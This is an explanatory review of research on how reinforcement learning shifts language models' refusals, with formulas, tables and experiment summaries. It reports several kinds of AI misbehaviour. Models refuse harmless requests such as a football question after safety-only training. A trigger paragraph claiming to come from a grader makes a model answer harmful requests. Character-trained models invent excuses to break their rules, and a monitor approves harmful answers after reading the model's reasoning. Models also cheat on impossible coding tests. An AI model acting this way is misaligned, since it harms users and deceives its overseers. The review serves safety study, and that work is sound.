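| 8% | 74% | 11.8 of 16 |
| 1% | 15% | 2.4 of 16 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.25 of 16 |

At a starting rate of 8%, most groups are useful from the first step, while at 0.1% a useful group appears about once every four steps, or about 15 times in 60 steps. Learning could still begin at the lower rate, because GRPO gives a lone rewarded answer a very large advantage, but it would probably begin later. The starting rate mainly affects how long this delay lasts.

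The 74% figure is idealized. The 8.1% is a share of requests, and a model that always answered 8% of them and never answered the rest would produce only unanimous groups. The scoring rule causes an error in the other direction. One harmful response and two refusals average at most 2.3, so a request that the model answers only occasionally usually doesn't count toward the 8.1%.

A harmless response can also earn more than a refusal. Under the judge's scoring guide, a flat refusal gets about 0.1 and a vague, partial answer about 0.3. As with the search agents' rewards, that small difference can push a model toward answering.

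Training stalls when the reward is zero for every response. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small Qwen model to find paths through graphs with ten long branches. Its success rate stayed at zero under ordinary training and under three methods meant to help when rewards are scarce. But when half of the training problems were smaller graphs with five branches, the model learned to solve the large ones too. Some other easy graphs didn't help, because the model could solve them with shortcuts that failed on the hard ones.

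### A trigger that started at zero

In another format, Khursheed and colleagues began each request with a paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders and to give low scores to cautious answers. Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 0% of harmful requests, with or without this paragraph. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and to fewer than 1% without it.

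Harmful answers could have occurred even though the measured rate was 0%, so this apparent counterexample may be consistent with the foothold idea. Suppose 3% of responses to every request were harmful and the rest were refusals. The test counts a request only if at least two of its three responses are harmful, so it would still have a 44% chance of scoring exactly zero. In training, 39% of the groups of 16 responses would contain at least one harmful answer.

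Easier prompts may also have helped. In each step, a quarter of the prompts combined the grader paragraph with chat requests or requests from the exaggerated-caution test, and the model earned rewards for answering them. It could have learned from these to answer fully whenever the paragraph was present, then tried the same on harmful requests. Khursheed and colleagues ran this experiment only once and didn't test these explanations.

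Partway through this run, the model also answered up to a third of the harmful requests that came without the paragraph, before the rate fell again. The penalty on answering requests without the paragraph could explain the fall. The penalty has little effect while the model refuses all of these requests, because the responses in each group score about the same. Once the model starts answering some of them, those answers score much worse than the refusals in the same group, and training can make them less likely.

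### Character training delayed the change

The study mainly tested whether *character training* protects a model against such a reward. Character training teaches a model to follow a written constitution, here a list of five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b on invented documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and finally with reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded the model for following them. The table gives harmful-answer rates on requests written as mathematics.

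| Starting model and reward | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, with a constitution judge scoring all other prompts | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

At step 60 of 120, the character-trained models were 22 points behind, but by the end they had almost caught up. Rewarding adherence to the constitution on all other prompts slowed the change further but didn't stop it. Part of that delay isn't specific to character training, because the same reward also limited ordinary gpt-oss-20b to 67% at step 60.

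A model that went through the same character training without the rule against harm reached 58.7% after 60 steps, so the rule doesn't explain the delay. That model had also started below 1%, which fits the idea that a lower starting rate delays learning.

But the delay was much shorter than the starting rates alone would suggest. If the earlier equation for GRPO with a reward for answering is scaled to match the rise from 8.1% to 82%, it predicts that a model starting at 1.4% would reach only about 6.5% after 60 steps and 76% after 120. Parameters shared between requests, which the equation leaves out, probably sped up learning, and the reward for partial answers may also have shortened the delay.

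### Reasoning that excuses an answer

The character-trained models often mentioned their rules and then argued that the rules did not apply. One described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". Khursheed and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, which means arguing toward a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. After 120 steps, such arguments preceded 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers and 34% of those from gpt-oss-20b, which often treated the request as a standard optimization problem.

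The judge that set the reward had no access to the reasoning, but GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with the answer it leads to. A character-trained model has learned to check its rules before answering. Its response gets a low reward if that check ends in a refusal, but can get a high one if it ends in an excuse to comply. Baum (2026) makes a similar argument based on incentives in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*.

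Howe and Carroll had already seen such excuses increase during training when the test prompt included rules that conflicted with the rewarded behavior. A small monitoring model was also increasingly likely to approve a harmful answer after reading the reasoning, even though it flagged the same answer when it didn't see the reasoning.

The reasoning does affect some decisions. Khursheed and colleagues started the reasoning of character-trained models, after 60 steps, with either a sentence about checking the constitution or one about restating the problem. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 comparisons. In 524 of those, the model refused after the constitution sentence and answered after the other. Most of the trained compliance remained even when the reasoning began with the constitution sentence, so the models had learned more than a habit of skipping the check.

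Excuses can also appear when nobody rewards harmful answers. *Self-Jailbreaking* examined models trained on mathematics, code or puzzles, including some trained only with reinforcement learning. The models often invented an innocent purpose for a harmful request, such as testing a shop's security. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning had also identified the request as harmful. One model's training data contained none of the common excuse phrases, so that model probably didn't copy its excuses from the data.

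### Comparison with ordinary training

Khursheed and colleagues describe their design as very contrived. A quarter of the prompts were harmful requests in the rewarded format, and training rewarded full answers to them. They tested one model of one size and trained only a small set of added parameters. The jump from 8% to 82% is therefore a poor estimate of what mathematics or search training would do. If a model already gives some harmful answers before training, that matters only if the reward favors those answers or something that makes them more likely.

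One control run is closer to ordinary training. It replaced the harmful requests written as mathematics with harmless ones in plain wording but kept the other mathematical prompts, so training never rewarded a harmful answer. The character-trained models' rate of harmful answers in the mathematical format rose from at most 1.4% to only about 8%, which was gpt-oss-20b's starting rate. Answering harmless requests in a format can apparently weaken refusals in that format, but the large change came from rewarding harmful answers. The small rise could still matter if later training did reward such answers, because the model would already be giving some for that training to reinforce.

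A second experiment in the study supports the same distinction. After training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, two character-trained models cheated on 52% and 13% of impossible programming problems. After training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, whose tests the models couldn't alter, they cheated on 0.5% and 6.4%.

The dependence on format is less artificial, since similar quirks appear in commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found them with a search tool they built, the same one that led to the mathematical rewrite. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused a routine coding request whose function names included financial terms such as "invoice" and "voucher". When the researchers reworded the prompts the tool had found and sampled each version 100 times, the unwanted behaviors still occurred in tens of percent of responses on average. In an open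 model with public training data, they traced many such failures to accidental patterns in the data.

Ordinary training could therefore change refusals in one format but not in another. A developer who tested gpt-oss-20b only on plain requests would have found almost no harmful answers before or after the 60 steps. Relatedly, Baum warns that a model able to tell safety training from task training may learn to follow its rules only in safety training.

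## Training that rewards safe answers

Developers reward models for safe answers more often than for harmful ones, and this can push a model just as firmly toward refusing borderline prompts. It can also cause *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones. In most published results, the push seems to come more from the reward, or from the people whose judgments it reflects, than from the starting model's initial tendency to refuse or comply.

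### Amplifying an annotator majority

In standard preference training, human annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then maximises the predicted reward minus a KL penalty of weight β. In the usual reward model, the difference in reward between two responses depends on the share of annotators who prefer each. If 60% prefer a refusal to an answer, the refusal's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

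Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the best possible model when there are only two responses. Let q be the share of annotators who prefer refusing. Then

new odds of refusal = old odds of refusal × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

Typical values of β are between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent is 10, and (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ is about 58. A starting model that refuses half the time would therefore end up refusing about 98% of the time. The table gives other results of the formula at β = 0.1.

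| Annotators who prefer refusing | Refusals after training, starting at 50% | Refusals after training, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 51% | 60% | 14% |
| 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 98% | 86% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 99.999% |

Here, training amplifies the annotators' majority preference rather than the model's own most common response. A model that answered a prompt nine times in ten before training would come to refuse it most of the time if six in ten annotators preferred a refusal. In the tipping-point formula, a is 1 and b comes entirely from the annotators, so this is a reward tilt.

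Rewarding safe answers can look exactly like sharpening, though. If the starting model refuses each prompt as often as annotators prefer refusing, the formula multiplies its log-odds of refusing by 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1. Instruction tuning on examples from similar annotators could bring a model fairly close to this condition. Researchers would need prompts that the model usually answers but annotators usually prefer to refuse, or the reverse, to tell the two explanations apart.

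The remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It keeps the model's responses plausible by the standards of the starting model (the cross-entropy part), and it rewards variety (the entropy part). Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy part its own weight, α, and leaves β on the cross-entropy part. The best model then has

new odds = (old odds)^(β/α) × (q / (1 − q))^(1/α)

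With α = 1 and a starting model that refuses half the time, 60% support for refusing produces 60% refusals. The starting model's refusal rate also has much less effect. If it were 90%, training would bring it to 65% at β = 0.1, compared with 99.8% under the standard penalty.

The method worked best with α between β and 1, because too much entropy lowered the quality of the responses. The experiments covered story writing, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and did not measure refusals. Matching annotators' views in exact proportion is also a doubtful goal for dangerous requests. If 95% of annotators want the model to refuse, a proportional model would still answer one time in twenty, and a user could keep asking until it did. Some disagreement between raters is also error, and Slocum and colleagues note that amplifying the majority can help to cancel it. In one of the datasets used,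 raters disagreed about 37% of the time.

### What the starting model passes on

In an earlier paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues focused more on the starting model's preferences. They studied the same kind of penalty at β = 1, where training doesn't amplify the annotators' majority. The starting model's odds of refusing still multiply the annotators' odds, so a model that started at 10% refusals would refuse only 14% of the time after training, even though 60% of annotators preferred refusing. If the starting model never gives one of the two responses, no reward can make it do so, an extreme case they call *preference collapse*.

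The two papers' results are consistent once the penalty β is taken into account. Raising a model's refusal rate from 10% to 50% takes a 90% majority of annotators preferring refusal at β = 1, but only about 55.5% at β = 0.1. At the penalties developers typically use, a small majority of annotators can override a model's strong initial tendency.

Xiao and colleagues also compared pairs of responses sampled from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model usually gave one response in a pair a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly divided. They suspect this is partly because the responses differ in length. To correct the mismatch, they replace the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, at least for responses that are plausible under the starting model. On the Llama model, this lowered the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 on their scale, which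 still left much of it in place.

### A reward for safety alone

Many newer methods use a classifier instead of annotators to score each response for safety. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method against a baseline of ordinary GRPO with a safe-or-unsafe reward. Such a reward acts mainly on borderline prompts, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the sampled responses receive the same reward.

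The table shows results for four reasoning models, in percent. The last column covers harmless prompts from XSTest that look harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0 → 34.5 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4 → 30.1 | 0.4 → 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 53.2 → 36.5 | 1.2 → 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 49.7 → 12.4 | 0.4 → 25.6 |

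The last model refused almost none of the harmless prompts before training and a quarter afterwards. Sharpening its decisions would have made those refusals even rarer. Sharpening its distribution over texts could in principle favor a stock apology, but the simpler explanation is that training pushed the model to refuse harmful prompts and this spread to similar-looking harmless ones. The two models whose harmful answers fell most also gained the most refusals of harmless prompts, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

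Over-refusal can be much more severe than this. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes early runs that trained a small model only on harmful prompts and rewarded only safety. The reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, the trained model cited the risk of injury and offered to talk about the rules instead. In a more extreme case, some of the examples used before reinforcement learning had empty reasoning. After training, the model left its reasoning blank and answered the football question with a one-sentence apology.

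This kind of safety reward gives the same full score to a thoughtful answer and a flat apology, so it does not reward the model for continuing to reason. The result is close to the collapse that Dymetman predicts under a weak KL penalty.

Rewarding safety can also shorten answers to ordinary questions without turning them into refusals. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained two models with a graded safety score in place of a yes-or-no verdict. On everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval test, the average answer from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in another. Adding a reward for helpfulness kept the average above 300. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. A graded score that measures only safety evidently doesn't prevent answers from getting shorter.

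### Mixing harmless and ambiguous prompts

After those early runs, Kim and colleagues developed a recipe called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) to keep the model from refusing everything. They began with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which doesn't normally write out its reasoning, and trained it on about 3,600 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, using a low learning rate and stopping early. The examples didn't have to be perfectly safe, because they were meant to give reinforcement learning varied reasoning to select from.

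Starting from a more heavily trained model gave a worse balance between safety and refusals. Kim and colleagues attribute this to lower diversity, but their measurements support that only weakly. They scored eight responses to each harmless training prompt. The best of the eight averaged 0.950 for the lightly trained model and 0.912 for the heavily trained one, while the overall averages were 0.912 and 0.849. The gap between the best and the average response was larger in the heavily trained model, so the lightly trained one may have been more helpful to begin with.

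The reinforcement learning used GRPO and 2,000 prompts. In each run, a fixed share of them, from 10% to 90%, were harmful. Half of the rest were ordinary instructions, and half were *ambiguous*, meaning harmless requests that models often mistake for harmful ones. The reward depended on the type of prompt:

- On harmful prompts, a moderation service rated the final answer, and any answer with a harm score below 0.1 earned the full reward.
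- On harmless and ambiguous prompts, a general preference model rated how well the answer completed the task.

A response with badly formatted reasoning earned nothing in either case.

Training on a larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer, but it also refused more harmless requests and reasoned more briefly. All the runs started from the same model, so its initial tendencies can't explain the differences between them. Including ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

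At most levels of safety, TARS models refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on the same prompts by supervised fine-tuning, by DPO, or by reinforcement learning without reasoning. With an even mix of prompts, the TARS model resisted 94% of attacks by PAIR, compared with 73% for the supervised model. In a PAIR attack, a second model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. Both figures exclude responses with incomplete reasoning, which were 5% of the supervised model's responses and almost none of the TARS model's.

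*AlphaAlign* (2025) also uses separate rewards. It rewards justified refusals of harmful requests, penalises refusals of harmless ones, and further rewards answers to harmless prompts that are of above-average quality. These methods push the model to refuse some prompts and answer others, depending on how the developer labelled them. A dual-use request has no obvious label, so the developer's choice determines whether the model is pushed to refuse or answer it. The resulting split between firm refusals and firm answers across prompts could easily be mistaken for sharpening.

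### Competing rewards within one response

Reasoning doesn't help with an ambiguous request if the model has effectively decided how to respond before reasoning. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that much safety reasoning only confirms such a decision. In four open models, the reasoning about 1,000 harmful prompts seldom became harmful, and when it did, the answer usually became more harmful too. Kim and Kumar wanted a model that would reason through a harmful interpretation and still answer safely, since this might help it recognise when a suspicious-looking request was harmless.

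They started from the lightly trained TARS model, before its reinforcement learning, and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward had two parts. One increased with the harmfulness of the reasoning, up to a cap of 0.3, and the other increased with the safety of the final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

The first version added the two parts together and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as the score could measure, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. GRPO probably made this worse, because it magnifies small differences in reward, and once all the answers in a group were equally safe, only the reasoning still differed.

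The harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute this to the KL budget that both kinds of prompt shared, because as the model kept changing on harmful prompts, its behavior on harmless ones changed too. They conclude that this made over-refusal worse, but their evidence is a helpfulness score that fell during training. The finished model still had a better combined score for safety and compliance than one trained on answer safety without the reward for harmful reasoning.

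Next they left out responses whose answers were already fully safe, and the reasoning became less harmful instead. In the starting model, harmful reasoning and harmful answers tend to occur together, so rewarding safer answers also reinforced the safer reasoning that preceded them.

The version that worked gave the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens separate advantages, each calculated from its own average and standard deviation. A response could then be rewarded for exploring a harmful reading in its reasoning and, independently, for ending safely. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus both had a weight of 0.001, except on answers to harmful prompts, where the entropy bonus was 0.005 for the first 200 steps. The higher bonus would discourage the model from settling on one stock refusal too early, but its effect is unknown because it wasn't compared with other settings.

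The combined score runs from 0 to 1. It is the quadratic mean of the share of attacks the model resists and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it doesn't refuse.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1.5B, reward for safe answers only | 0.892 |
| TARS, 7B | 0.909 |
| 1.5B, competing rewards added together | 0.910 |
| 1.5B, competing rewards kept separate (SEAR) | 0.930 |

The gains are modest, and a quadratic mean slightly favors models that do much better on one measure than on the other. Each 1.5B result comes from averaging the parameters of four training runs, so the results don't show how much the score varies between runs. The method also makes the model write harmful text in its reasoning, which could be a problem wherever users can read it.

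### Scoring the response instead of the decision

OpenAI's safe-completion training, described by Yuan and colleagues, rewards a response for being safe and helpful rather than for refusing or complying. One reward model scores how well the response follows the safety policy, and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is the product of the two scores. A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives, so a refusal that suggests a safer option can score well.

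Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that redirects the user. Take a dual-use request and four possible responses, with invented scores:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
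| General explanation | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Complete instructions | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

This reward favors neither extreme, whereas a reward for safety alone would have favored both refusals equally and a reward for compliance would have favored the complete instructions.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They compared the versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other version on benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses were also slightly more helpful on dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because they offered useful redirections instead of flat refusals.

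Among the released models, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. That comparison is less informative because the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also changed its policy on illicit requests to allow general information that earlier models had to withhold.

Unsafe responses also became less harmful. Among unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two specially trained versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's more helpful 30% of the time.

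### Tipping at the level of detail

A graded reward removes the direct incentive to move toward a flat refusal or full compliance, but two other kinds of tipping could remain.

Training could shift probability between responses that score equally well. Suppose the model in the invented example starts with a 50% chance of a general explanation, 30% for a refusal with alternatives, and 10% for each of the others. The average reward is 0.5, so both of the good responses have an advantage of 0.1. In the equation from Sinha and colleagues, the log of the ratio of explanations to refusals with alternatives grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.02. The model would explain more often and refuse with alternatives less often, although both responses earn the same reward. As with any such tie, this depends on the KL penalty and on how training carries out the update.

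The other could occur at the edge of what the safety policy allows. Each useful detail raises the helpfulness score until the safety score begins to fall. If the safety score falls gradually, the best response lies in the middle. If it falls abruptly, the best response stops just short of the limit, and one more sentence can remove most of the reward. The model then still makes a nearly yes-or-no decision, but about a particular detail rather than the whole request.

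The milder failures in OpenAI's results suggest that training changed how much detail the model gives when it fails. Later evidence shows that models still do not reliably keep their answers within safe limits. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, plus four paraphrases of each dual-use version. Small changes in the wording of a dual-use request often changed the response from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

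High-level answers were not reliably safe either, because they often left out the procedure but still revealed a useful mechanism or weak point. A safe-completion reward that treats answers as safe because they are general would therefore reinforce some harmful responses. Responses were much safer when the model turned the request into a less risky task and gave concrete help with that task.

The average score on dual-use prompts was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives unsafe responses no credit for helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.63, but it had also generated the prompts. When models stayed safe on both the benign and the dual-use version of a task, they scored only 0.04 lower on the dual-use one. Uppaal and colleagues infer that most of the loss on dual-use prompts comes from crossing the safety limit rather than from safe answers becoming less helpful. That fits with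 a sharp boundary remaining, but the comparison covers many models with different training, so it can't show that safe-completion training created or moved the boundary.

Partial answers seem to be rare when requests include images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that take both pictures and text and found that the GPT-5 family gave safe completions most often, but only 7.9% of the time on average. The larger models still mostly either refused or complied.

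Neither benchmark compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could test whether tipping has moved to the level of detail by sampling a dual-use prompt many times at both points and rating how much operational detail each response contains. If training only made the model more cautious, the ratings would fall together. If it sharpened an existing tendency, they would cluster around the level that was already most common, even when another level earned the same reward.
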